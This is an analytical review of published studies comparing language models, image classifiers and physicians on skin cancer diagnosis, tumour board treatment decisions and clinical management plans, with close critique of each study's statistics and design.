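Some mistakes in diagnosis matter much more than others. If a model mistakes a mole for a seborrhoeic keratosis, the right plan is still to leave it alone. If it mistakes a seborrhoeic keratosis for an actinic keratosis, as both LLMs did with a growth on one patient's leg, the patient may get treatment for something harmless. The worst mistake is to discharge a patient who has cancer. Both LLMs called one of the melanomas, on a patient's ear, a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised discharge, although the classifier recognised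 it as a melanoma.

Yet the classifier's errors could be more dangerous. It missed 17 melanomas and called 14 of them moles or seborrhoeic keratoses. GPT-6 Astra missed 22 but called 14 of them basal cell carcinoma, which is also a cancer and would not normally lead to discharge. It therefore mistook at most eight melanomas for something harmless. So a clinic that discharged patients on the first-choice diagnosis alone might send home more patients with melanoma if it used the classifier than if it used GPT-6 Astra, although the classifier was right more often. Lynch also set a decision threshold for the classifier. A cautious threshold could prevent many of these discharges, but it could also lead to more biopsies of harmless lesions.

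GPT-6 Astra was safer on melanoma partly because it diagnosed basal cell carcinoma so often. It gave that diagnosis for 75 lesions, when only 25 were basal cell carcinomas, which also explains why it identified all 25. A tool that flags almost every lesion as cancer misses few cancers, but it doesn't save the dermatologist much work.

Mistaking a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma can also cause harm, because the two cancers need different treatment plans. Melanoma can spread early, and surgeons remove it with margins that depend on its depth, whereas treatment for a low-risk basal cell carcinoma can often wait. A biopsy before treatment would reveal the mistake, but a doctor who trusted the model might skip the biopsy. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake with 95% confidence for one pale melanoma.

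Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 18 NHS trusts in south-east England began using DERM in October 2026. DERM is a specialised skin cancer system, not a general-purpose chatbot, and it discharges patients with harmless lesions without involving a dermatologist. Lynch's results give no reason to expect that a chatbot could safely replace DERM.

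### Good diagnosis, worse management

Lynch's test did not include doctors. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes a much larger study by Anriot and colleagues in JAMA Dermatology, which compared 652 physicians with three image systems, none of them LLMs, on 1,117 cases. The cases included rare and difficult lesions, and the photographs varied in quality as they do in ordinary practice. One system was an older classifier, and the other two were versions of PanDerm, a newer model trained on a wide range of skin images.

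| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct, out of nine categories |
|---|---|
| Experts, more than 10 years of experience with magnified images | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, magnified images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older classifier | 56.7% |

PanDerm did worse with more information, so we can't assume that Lynch's LLMs would have improved if they had been given the patient's age and history. Dermflow did score far higher when it was given a history, but those histories were tidy and typical of the disease. Whether extra facts help seems to depend on how well a particular system uses them.

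Treatment often depends on a simpler question than which of nine diagnoses is right, namely whether the lesion is malignant. Here PanDerm beat the physicians. It cleared 94% of the harmless lesions (its specificity), compared with the physicians' 65%. LaGrego also gives balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and sensitivity, where sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a reader catches. It was 0.82 for PanDerm and 0.65 for the physicians. If these figures describe the same set of decisions, then

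sensitivity = 2 × balanced accuracy − specificity

which gives about 70% for PanDerm and 65% for the average physician. PanDerm's lead therefore came mostly from raising fewer false alarms, and it still missed about three malignant lesions in ten. The expert dermatologists caught the most. A clinic that used PanDerm to decide on biopsies would probably do fewer unnecessary ones, but it couldn't safely send home everyone whom PanDerm cleared.

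Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes Anriot and colleagues as seeing the most promise in helping doctors early in their careers. They also want general doctors to keep learning to recognise skin cancer themselves. Doctors who stopped would have little chance of noticing when a system like this had missed a cancer.

In an earlier trial in 2023, researchers tested two smartphone algorithms, which also weren't LLMs, at skin cancer centres in Vienna and Sydney. The algorithms diagnosed well, but the doctors were clearly better at deciding on treatment, according to Gesund.at (2023), an Austrian medical news site. A likely reason is that an image algorithm has little information beyond the lesion. A doctor can see that a mole looks like the patient's twenty others and leave it alone, or remove a slightly odd one because the patient has had melanoma before.

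An LLM could in principle take such facts into account, because a doctor can type them in. But it would also have to read the lesion correctly, and the older classifier did this better than both LLMs in Lynch's test. One remedy is to have a specialised classifier read the image and an LLM or a doctor write the plan.

Some evidence supports having a doctor work with AI. In *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device*, 36 American dermatologists decided how to manage 50 lesions, half of them malignant, then decided again after seeing an image classifier's output. They chose correctly more often with the output, for both malignant and harmless lesions. But they always judged the cases without it first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

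## Do models recommend what cancer specialists recommend?

Cancer boards record a treatment decision for each patient, so researchers can easily check whether a model would have chosen the same treatment. According to Babic and colleagues, a 2025 review by Hao and colleagues found 56 studies of language models in cancer decisions, covering 15 types of cancer. The better models agree with boards on most patients with common cancers, but much of that agreement comes from patients whose treatment was fairly obvious. In a few small studies, oncologists instead scored models' and specialists' plans side by side without knowing who wrote each one. The best models' plans scored about as well as the specialists' plans.

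### 151 melanoma patients in Tuzla

Babic and colleagues used the records of 151 consecutive patients with newly diagnosed melanoma whose cases the tumour board at the university hospital in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina, had discussed between 2020 and 2024. Between August and October 2025, the researchers gave each case to four models through their ordinary chat websites. They first uploaded the American and European melanoma guidelines for the year of the patient's diagnosis, so that a model wouldn't lose marks for recommending something introduced later. The prompt told the model to act as a tumour board and described the patient in a few lines. Because they used chat websites, the researchers couldn't check how much each model relied on the guidelines.

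Four oncologists, three of them from outside Tuzla, then rated how closely each answer agreed with the board's decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They didn't know which model had written each answer. Each model received 604 ratings.

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 1 or 2 | Ratings above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 3.30 | 39 | 93.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.26 | 34 | 94.4% |
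| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.13 | 115 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 | 125 | 79.3% |

The two ChatGPT models were nearly tied on agreement, but ChatGPT-5 Thinking did better on clarity, coverage and following guidelines. The oncologists reported no answers that invented facts about a patient. Low ratings mostly went to incomplete answers, especially when Gemini or DeepSeek got the cancer's stage wrong or was vague about the next treatment.

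### How hard were the cases?

The board chose surgery alone for 102 of the 151 patients (67.6%). A program that always answered "surgery" would therefore have picked the board's type of treatment about two-thirds of the time. For 69 patients (45.7%), the board had only one treatment option to consider.

The prompts may also have contained part of the answer. The paper's example is a woman of 76 with a melanoma on her trunk. According to her prompt, surgeons had already removed the tumour, more skin around it and some lymph nodes, and the extra skin contained no cancer cells. If the board chose surgery alone for her, the model had little left to recommend except follow-up and possibly a drug to prevent a relapse. Many other patients had probably also had surgery, since 114 of the 151 had results from a sentinel node biopsy, an operation to remove the first lymph nodes that a melanoma would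 spread to.

The harder decisions concerned 42 patients for whom the board recommended immunotherapy, drugs aimed at a mutation in the tumour, or adjuvant therapy (treatment after surgery to prevent a relapse). Babic and colleagues write that the models differed more on patients like these, but they give the breakdown only in a supplement and warn that the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

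The published totals limit how badly each model could have done on the 42 harder patients, who account for 168 of its ratings. Even if all of a model's ratings of 2 or below had gone to these patients, 80% of their ratings would still have been above 2 for ChatGPT-4o, 77% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking, 32% for Gemini and 26% for DeepSeek. So the two ChatGPT models probably did reasonably well even on these patients, while the results for Gemini and DeepSeek could have been anything from excellent to poor.

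Some of the low marks reflected the availability of treatments rather than medical knowledge. The oncologists disagreed with each other mainly when a model recommended immunotherapy or another drug treatment that not all their hospitals could offer. Those from hospitals with less access tended to rate such advice as less applicable. Sengupta and Panda suspected that availability had also affected their dermatologists' scores, but could not confirm it.

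### When one answer is usually right

Other boards also make one decision far more often than any other. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, which covered cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, models agreed with the board about 60% to 70% of the time. But 77 of the board's 107 decisions (72%) were for chemotherapy, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment at least as often.

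The problem is even clearer in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, which covers 17 patients. The board recommended treatment aimed at a cure for 15 of them. A small Google model, gemma-3-12b, agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases, just one more than if it had always answered "cure". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed in only 10.

A model can also score well overall and still fail completely on one group of patients. *Pancreatic Tumour Boards and AI Decision Limits* describes a study in which the prompting methods with the best overall results identified none of the patients who needed treatment before surgery. Showing the model a few worked examples helped it find some of these patients, but it then misclassified many others. A hospital would learn much more from separate agreement rates for each treatment than from one overall percentage.

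### Why agreement isn't quality

In the Tuzla study, oncologists rated model recommendations by how well they matched the board's decisions, so the board's own decisions would each have scored a perfect 4. A model would have lost marks for recommending a better treatment than the board did and gained them for repeating the board's mistakes. The study therefore couldn't have shown that a model was better than the board. Babic and colleagues accept this and describe their result as a measure of what melanoma experts would find acceptable, not of accuracy or benefit to patients.

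Another board might have given different answers. *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) used five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, that 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria had already considered. In the typical case, only a third of the boards backed the most popular recommendation. For a tumour behind the knee, the 21 boards proposed 18 different plans. A model that always gave the most popular answer would have agreed with any one board only about a third of the time. Melanoma boards probably agree more often, because many of their patients need only surgery, but nobody put the 151 Tuzla cases to a second board.

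Disagreement between boards doesn't explain every unusual answer from a model. For a tumour in the groin, three of the four models in the sarcoma study mostly recommended surgery with radiotherapy and no chemotherapy, which none of the 21 boards had proposed. The boards' most popular plan for that patient included heating the tumour area during chemotherapy. No model recommended this, but the researchers regard the method as a regional practice.

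One way around the problem is to accept a plan if it matches either the board's recommendation or a guideline. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* used this approach for 65 patients with a rare tumour of the digestive tract. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the board in 76.9% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 53.8%. When agreement with the guidelines also counted, the figures rose to 80.0% and 63.1%. About a fifth of the DeepSeek-R1 plans that differed from the board's therefore matched a guideline.

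A stricter method is to check the tumour board's recommendations against the guidelines too. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* for 30 patients who had just had surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel. A surgeon worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. GPT-5.4 Thinking answered each case three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. The model and the board each fully followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases.

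The model and the board each followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. Both did so in 17, only the model in 4, only the board in 4, and neither in 5. With 30 patients, the true rate behind an observed 70% could easily be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, so the tie doesn't prove that the two are equally good at following guidelines. They may also have departed from the guidelines for different reasons. A board may know that a patient is too weak for chemotherapy or doesn't want it, while the model had only a structured summary.

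The model did worse on advanced disease. It followed the guidelines for all 10 patients with stage I cancer, 11 of the 18 with stage II or III, and neither of the 2 with stage IV. Its answers also varied between runs. When Krollmann and colleagues tested it against three sets of guidelines, all three runs agreed in only 68% of the comparisons. Most studies query a model only once per patient, so their results can't show whether it gives a recommendation consistently or gave it by chance.

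Models err towards both too much treatment and too little. When GPT-5.4 Thinking departed seriously from the guidelines, it recommended too much treatment as often as too little. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one of the two models was more cautious than the board. The models in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* tended to be more aggressive. One board had recommended radiotherapy after an operation, but the models recommended another scan first and then possibly a second operation.

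The most important question is whether patients do better when their treatment matches the model's advice. Babic and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues of more than 13,000 people with liver cancer, in which three models' recommendations matched the doctors' decisions only 27% to 33% of the time. Patients with early cancer lived longer if their treatment matched the models' advice, but those with advanced cancer did not. This is weak evidence that the advice was good, because patients who are fit enough for the standard treatment tend to live longer anyway.

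### Scoring the specialists too

Specialists' plans can also lose marks when they are scored blind. Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, compared the treatment that 27 patients in Bucharest had received with recommendations from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok. A specialist scored each patient's five plans out of 5 without knowing the source of each plan. The real treatments averaged 4.52 and the models between 4.37 and 4.48. A second specialist gave higher scores overall and rated three of the models slightly above the real treatments. Neither set of differences was statistically significant.

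Only one plan seemed potentially unsafe to both reviewers, and it was the treatment a patient had actually received. One case is weak evidence, but a study like the one in Tuzla would have counted that plan as the correct answer.

The scores were so high, with none below 3, that they left little room to separate good plans from better ones. Popescu and colleagues disclose that the main reviewer was married to the lead researcher, and they added the second reviewer for that reason. The human plans were only partly records of care. A senior oncologist arranged them under the same seven headings as the models' plans and wrote three of the sections himself, including possible alternatives and the main concern, because doctors don't usually write these down.

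In the larger blinded study, Lyu and colleagues tested GatorOnco, a model they built at the University of Florida to plan bowel cancer treatment. For each of 79 patients, they compared a plan by GatorOnco with one by oncologists and one by the small Llama model on which GatorOnco is based. Five oncologists at the university's hospital scored the 237 plans from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | GatorOnco | Oncologists | Difference |
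|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | −0.02 |
| Follows current guidelines | 4.04 | 3.98 | +0.06 |
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | +0.27 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | +0.39 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The raters gave the Llama model a much lower safety score, so they could recognise worse plans. This makes the tie between GatorOnco and the oncologists more informative than the one in Bucharest. But the average could still be 4.22 if a few of the plans could have killed someone.

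GatorOnco also had a home advantage. Its developers trained it on the hospital's own notes and on 316 of its bowel cancer patients. In the last stage of training, it earned points for matching the oncologists' plans. It got nothing if it chose the wrong type of treatment, such as surgery where they had chosen chemotherapy. If the type was right, it earned

points = 1 + 0.5 × (2 × number of drugs in both plans ÷ total number of drugs in the two plans)

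If the oncologists had chosen FOLFOX (folinic acid, fluorouracil and oxaliplatin) and the model proposed CAPOX (capecitabine and oxaliplatin), oxaliplatin would account for two of the five drugs listed across both plans. The model would score 1 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 1.2 out of 1.5. After enough training on this score, a model should write plans that oncologists at that hospital like, though oncologists elsewhere might like them less.

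The blinding may also have been incomplete. Two of the five raters had helped to prepare the patients' cases and might have recognised plans they had already read. However, the oncologists' plans had an unusual advantage, because colleagues completed any unfinished ones and corrected clear errors before the comparison. GatorOnco therefore tied with edited plans, which are harder to match than the notes doctors write on a busy day.

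The result provides little evidence about general-purpose chatbots, because the raters scored no leading commercial model. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards, so its low safety score shouldn't be used to judge the models that people use now.

### Better than younger doctors?

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, compared doctors at different career stages with their model HCC-STAR, which recommends a ranked list of treatments for the most common liver cancer. Senior specialists picked 60 cases that varied in cancer stage and difficulty, and agreed on the best treatments for each.

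HCC-STAR's first choice matched the senior specialists' in 79.2% of cases. Three residents averaged 63.3%, four attending physicians with five to ten years of experience averaged 66.7%, and the best of the other language models reached 70.0%. Because these figures measure agreement with the senior specialists, they can show that the model was closer to them than the younger doctors were, but not that it was as good as they were or better. Cui and colleagues also had specialists score the quality and safety of written recommendations without knowing who wrote them, but the specialists scored only those from HCC-STAR and two other models, not any from doctors.

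The doctors also worked very fast. Residents averaged 26 seconds per case and attendings 59, although each case included a history, blood tests and scan reports. They might well choose differently when treating a liver cancer patient in a clinic.

At least two weeks later, the doctors saw the cases again with HCC-STAR's advice. The residents' first-choice accuracy rose to 73.0%, still below the model's score. The attendings' first-choice accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.2%, although their lists of two or three options improved and they took less than half as long. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four attendings. Still, the paper's claim that the model helps doctors decide more accurately holds for the residents' first choices but not for the attendings'.

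Cui and colleagues also estimate that patients would typically survive 51 months on HCC-STAR's recommendations, compared with 29 or 32 months under two standard staging systems. No patient was treated on the model's advice. When a patient hadn't received the recommended treatment, the researchers used the survival time of a patient who had. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, fitter patients may have lived longer anyway, so a program that recommended surgery for everyone might look excellent by this method. Cui and colleagues say that the estimate doesn't show cause and effect.

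### A board made of models

The Tuzla researchers told each model to act as a whole tumour board. Bokov and colleagues used separate specialist roles in AI Consilium, a benchmark of second opinions on 300 difficult published cases from all of medicine. A model chooses up to five roles, such as neurologist or radiologist, and writes an opinion in each. It then combines the opinions into a report and votes on it in each role. If it objects in any role, it can revise the report, for up to five rounds.

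An AI judge, adjusted to match physicians' ratings, scored eight models on 190 of the cases. The combined reports scored higher than the leading role's opinion on every criterion the two shared. On a scale of 0 to 3, factual accuracy rose by 0.65 points and safety by 0.23. Management, the score closest to the quality of a treatment plan, rose by only 0.03, from 2.71 to 2.74. The leading roles had already scored close to the maximum there, leaving little room to improve.

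The format mattered more. Reports with set headings for diagnosis, treatment and warnings scored 0.30 points higher for management than free text, but 0.12 points lower for safety. The safety difference may be unreliable, because Bokov and colleagues found that the judge's safety scores differed from the physicians' by about one point on average.

The roles agreed in 97.8% of reports, usually within two rounds. This is much less reassuring than agreement among five real specialists, because one model played every role and would tend to make the same mistake in each. Reports that took more rounds didn't score higher. The benchmark also had no second opinions from doctors for comparison, so it can rank models but can't show whether any of them matches a human board.

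Agreement rates don't measure whether a model notices something the specialists missed, which is when a second opinion is most useful. In the head and neck study, gemma-3-12b pointed out an unrelated finding on one patient's scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a further examination to its recommendation.

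## How do models compare with physicians on written and simulated cases?

Language models now tend to score higher than general doctors on treatment plans, both for written cases and for patients played by actors. In a trial that ended in April 2024, GPT-4 averaged 44% on five written cases, while doctors using their usual reference works averaged 36%. A newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, later typically scored 89% on the same cases. In a trial with actors, specialists judged plans from AMIE, Google's research system, appropriate more often than plans from primary care physicians. The models' lead is more certain than its size, partly because some of the scoring rewards longer answers.

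### How AMIE writes a plan

AMIE consists of a dialogue agent, which chats with the patient, and a planning agent, which writes the treatment plan. Both are built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced several times.

When the patient sends a message, the dialogue agent takes a few seconds to decide what to ask or answer, draft a reply, and revise it against a list of criteria. In the background, AMIE keeps a record with a summary of the patient, the likely diagnoses and the current plan. The record carries over between visits, so AMIE can change the plan at a second visit if a drug hasn't worked.

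The planning agent is slower. It drafts four plans from about six guideline documents, then merges the plans into one. Its full library contains 10.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), about five times what Gemini could process at once. The agent therefore compares its search queries with a short summary of each document, then processes the closest matches in full, typically 30 to 50 pages each. Every draft analyzes the patient, sets the goals of treatment, and recommends tests, treatments and follow-up, in that order and with citations.

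The software limits which citations the model can write, which should stop it from inventing a guideline, but the model could still cite a real guideline that doesn't support the advice. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the Nature version of the study, that future systems should check whether their citations support their advice.

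### The trial with actors

The 100 scenarios covered heart disease, lung disease, digestive disease, women's health and urology, and a group that combined neurology with muscle and joint problems. None came from dermatology. Many were designed to be difficult, with patients who hid something or had several diseases whose treatments conflicted. Each scenario ran over three visits, with new symptoms and test results at the second and third. A scenario could span months, but the actual visits were only a day or two apart, which probably helped the doctors remember their patients.

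After each visit, AMIE and the doctor filled in the same form with their tests, treatments, follow-up and chosen guidelines. Specialists rated the forms and chat transcripts without knowing which came from AMIE. Palepu and colleagues used 10 specialists for the March 2025 preprint and 30 for the June 2026 Nature version, in which three specialists rated each visit and the median rating counted. The doctors, scenarios and model appear to be the same in both versions, so the differences in results probably come from the raters.

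| Share of plans with a favourable rating | AMIE, 2025 | PCPs, 2025 | AMIE, 2026 | PCPs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate, visit 1 | 88% | 74% | 95% | 72% |
| Treatments precise enough, visit 1 | 94% | 67% | 96% | 62% |
| Tests precise enough, visit 1 | 91% | 91% | 98% | 87% |
| Right guidelines chosen, visit 1 | 92% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines, visit 1 | 89% | 75% | 91% | 87% |
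| No inappropriate tests, visit 3 | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |

With the new raters, AMIE's lead on the appropriateness of the whole plan grew from 14 points to 23. This lead was statistically significant only at the first visit in the preprint, but at all three visits in the Nature version. AMIE's lead in choosing the right guidelines shrank from 16 points to 4, while AMIE gained an 11-point lead on the precision of tests, where the two sides had been level. If a change of raters can alter results this much, any single figure from either version should be treated with some caution.

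AMIE's lead on precise treatments was large in both versions. An exact drug and dose are more useful to a patient than "prescribe an antibiotic", but the trial may exaggerate the gap. The doctors typed their plans into a blank form, whereas prescribing software in a clinic often fills in a standard dose and requires one for every order. Liévin and colleagues expect such software to improve AMIE's results. It would probably improve the doctors' results more, since their plans left out more of these details.

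On other questions, the model and the doctors differed little or not at all. They were about equally good at choosing guidelines after the first visit. The doctors were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the follow-up visits in the preprint, and at the third visit in the Nature version, but they did not do significantly better on any question.

Two of AMIE's reported wins don't hold up. Both versions list the first or second visit's follow-up advice as a significant lead, but the scores were 100% against 98% in the preprint and 100% against 97% in the Nature version. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios where one side got a favourable rating and the other didn't. With 100 scenarios, a score of 100% against 97% means exactly three such scenarios, all won by AMIE. If the two sides were equally good, all three would go the same way a quarter of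 the time:

p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The p-value for 100% against 98% is 0.5. The Nature version also reports the model's lead in following guidelines at the first visit as significant (91% against the doctors' 87%), but with only four scenarios, the exact test can't give a p-value below 0.125. The paper gives the same two percentages for choosing guidelines, so someone may have copied them to the wrong place. The doctors' true figure for following guidelines may be lower than 87%, since it was 75% both in the preprint and at the second visit in the Nature version.

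### Was AMIE "non-inferior"?

Both versions conclude that AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the doctors' plans. In a clinical trial, this normally means that the researchers decided in advance on the largest shortfall they would accept, called the margin, and then showed that the true shortfall was almost certainly smaller. Neither version gives a margin in its statistical methods. McNemar's test is designed to detect a difference, and failing to find one doesn't show that two sets of plans are equally good.

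The choice of non-inferiority margin hardly matters for the appropriateness of the whole plan, because AMIE did better, but it matters for questions where the scores were close. For example, AMIE avoided inappropriate tests at the third visit in 88% of scenarios and the doctors in 90%. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points in the doctors' favour to 7 points in AMIE's. AMIE would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 15 points and narrowly fail one with a margin of 10. So "scored higher on most questions, with no clear difference on the rest" describes the results more fairly than "non-inferior".

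### Specialists marking general doctors

In the AMIE trial, specialists rated plans written by AMIE and by PCPs. A cardiologist might expect a plan for heart failure to include details that a PCP would leave to the cardiologist who sees the patient next. AMIE's plans came closer to what the specialists wanted than the PCPs' plans did. No specialist wrote plans for the same scenarios, so the trial can't show how AMIE would compare with one. In the cancer studies, where specialists wrote the human plans, the best models only matched them. In Sengupta and Panda's study, dermatologists gave slightly higher scores to their colleagues than to the models.

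The library that AMIE searched was also well suited to this test. Each scenario drew on two guidelines, one from NICE (the British body that issues guidance to the health service) and one from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors. All 100 guidelines behind the scenarios were in the library. Each scenario also came with a reference plan in line with its guidelines, and 6 of the 15 questions that the specialists answered were about the use of guidelines.

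The doctors could search the same library as AMIE, with no time limit after the chat ended. But they practised in Canada and India, and may have had little experience with British guidelines. Few doctors would read six long documents for one patient, as AMIE did each time. In an ordinary clinic, the right guideline may not exist or may not be in the library, and experienced doctors depart from guidelines more often than novices do, sometimes for good reasons.

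The specialists also rated broader features of management reasoning, including shared decisions. About half of these comparisons were ties, and AMIE was rated higher in most of the rest. The raters weren't told who had written what, but they read whole transcripts, and the published methods describe no normalisation of style, so they may have recognised AMIE by its style.

A separate test of drug knowledge used 600 multiple-choice questions and no patients, and three PCPs in each of two countries answered the questions for comparison. On the questions that pharmacists rated as harder, AMIE got 57.9% right with drug references available and the doctors 47.8%. On the easier questions, AMIE's lead of 73.8% to 67.4% was not significant. The questions were unusually hard for Gemini because the researchers had kept only those it couldn't answer without the drug's label. Still, AMIE got about four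 in ten of the harder questions wrong even with references, which is a reason to have a pharmacist check its prescriptions.

### Doctors working with GPT-4

A hospital is more likely to give its doctors a model than to replace them with one. Goh and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with 92 American doctors in internal, emergency or family medicine, of whom 67 were fully qualified and 25 were still in training. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4.

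The doctors had an hour to answer questions on up to five written cases, which Goh and colleagues adapted for the trial from a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. Each case arrived in parts, and the doctors couldn't change an earlier answer when new information came in. Graders marked the answers from the rubrics without knowing which group a doctor was in, and GPT-4's own answers were mixed in with the rest.

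The final results appeared in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025):

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with reference works only | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |

Using GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The doctors who used it did no better than GPT-4 alone, but the interval for that difference, from about 9 points in GPT-4's favour to 7 in the doctors', is too wide to rule out a contribution from the doctors. GPT-4 alone gave only 25 answers, five per case, and its lead over the doctors without it was not quite significant (p = 0.074).

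Doctors using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than the other doctors, who averaged eleven and a half. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that the extra time could mean more careful thought or just the work of checking the model. Time alone doesn't seem to explain the higher scores, because a gain of 5.4 points remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found an average time difference of only 0.4 minutes, though the true figure could be more than four minutes in either direction.

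### Who should go first?

If doctors with GPT-4 do no better than GPT-4 alone, they may be using it badly. Some of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They gave 70 doctors a customised GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. They randomly assigned some doctors to see the model's assessment before giving their own, and the others to give theirs first.

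This trial mainly tested diagnosis, and its scores are not comparable with those of the management trial, which used different cases and scoring. Doctors averaged 75% with reference works only, 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The difference between the last two was not significant overall. On the part closest to a treatment plan, which covered the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

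The 75% came from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the model's, so their improvement to 82% may be partly due to thinking about each case again. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the second opinion but fell in 12.

The model also seems to have copied from the doctor's answer when the doctor went first, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues looked closely at 58 cases. The model's next steps included all of the doctor's in 24% of cases when the model went first, and in 52% when the doctor went first. A doctor who wants to know whether a plan has missed something should probably ask the model before showing it the plan.

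### From 42% to 89%

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports the largest published gap between a model and doctors on management. The study gave the same five cases that Goh and colleagues used to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and built to reason before answering. The cases ranged from the choice of antibiotics to conversations about the end of life, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*.

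| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Doctors with reference works only | 34% |

An earlier preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reported a score of 86% for o1-preview, using one answer per case, whereas the Science paper used three. In the final analysis, the model scored 48.4 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5).

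Only o1-preview's row is new. The other three come from the earlier trial, in which doctors answered under a time limit, more than four months before o1-preview was released, and different people marked their work. The two doctors who marked o1-preview's answers had no human answers to mark alongside them and presumably knew that a model had written everything. This comparison is therefore weaker than the one for GPT-4, which graders marked blind. But in the earlier trial, the graders' scores for a case were within 10% of each other 82% of the time, so generous marking alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points.

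o1-preview is also unlikely to have memorised the rubrics, because its training data ended in October 2023, before the trial began. It might have learned something from the original podcasts, though the doctors could have heard those too.

### Do the rubrics reward writing more?

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response to the Science paper, the blogger allenlimd argues that the rubrics mostly measure how many things an answer lists. On a question about how to investigate unintentional weight loss, an answer can earn 19 points across 22 items and loses none for a wrong or unnecessary test. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford enough food.

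Suppose a doctor orders the three tests most likely to find the cause and plans to order others if they are negative. A model that lists those three tests and fifteen more gets a much higher mark, although many doctors would rather send a patient to the doctor. The doctor may also have meant to ask the food question but left it out because there were four more cases to finish within the hour.

Goh and colleagues' own data support part of this criticism. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7, so longer answers could account for over 40% of the benefit. This adjustment may go too far, because if a doctor adds something important because of GPT-4, the answer gets both longer and better. The researchers also capped the points for each question, which limits how many a long list can get.

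Length is a less convincing explanation for o1-preview's 89%. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, a gap of 48 points would take about 16,000 extra characters per case, or more than 2,500 words. The rate might differ for a model, but GPT-4 also tends to write at length, and it scored only 42% with the same prompt and rubrics. o1-preview must have included more of what the experts were looking for.

The experts' criteria may still be too general. GPT-5 scored well on most questions when Buckley and colleagues gave it only the beginning of a case. A model can apparently do very well by listing what any good doctor might consider for that kind of patient. Choosing among those options for a particular patient is the harder part of management reasoning, and these rubrics don't test it well.

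allenlimd also argues that the model's advantage was "small or absent" on tasks that reward focused judgement. This is less persuasive. One of his examples is a set of six diagnostic cases on which o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than doctors with reference works. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but 20 points is not a small advantage, and a larger study might have confirmed it.

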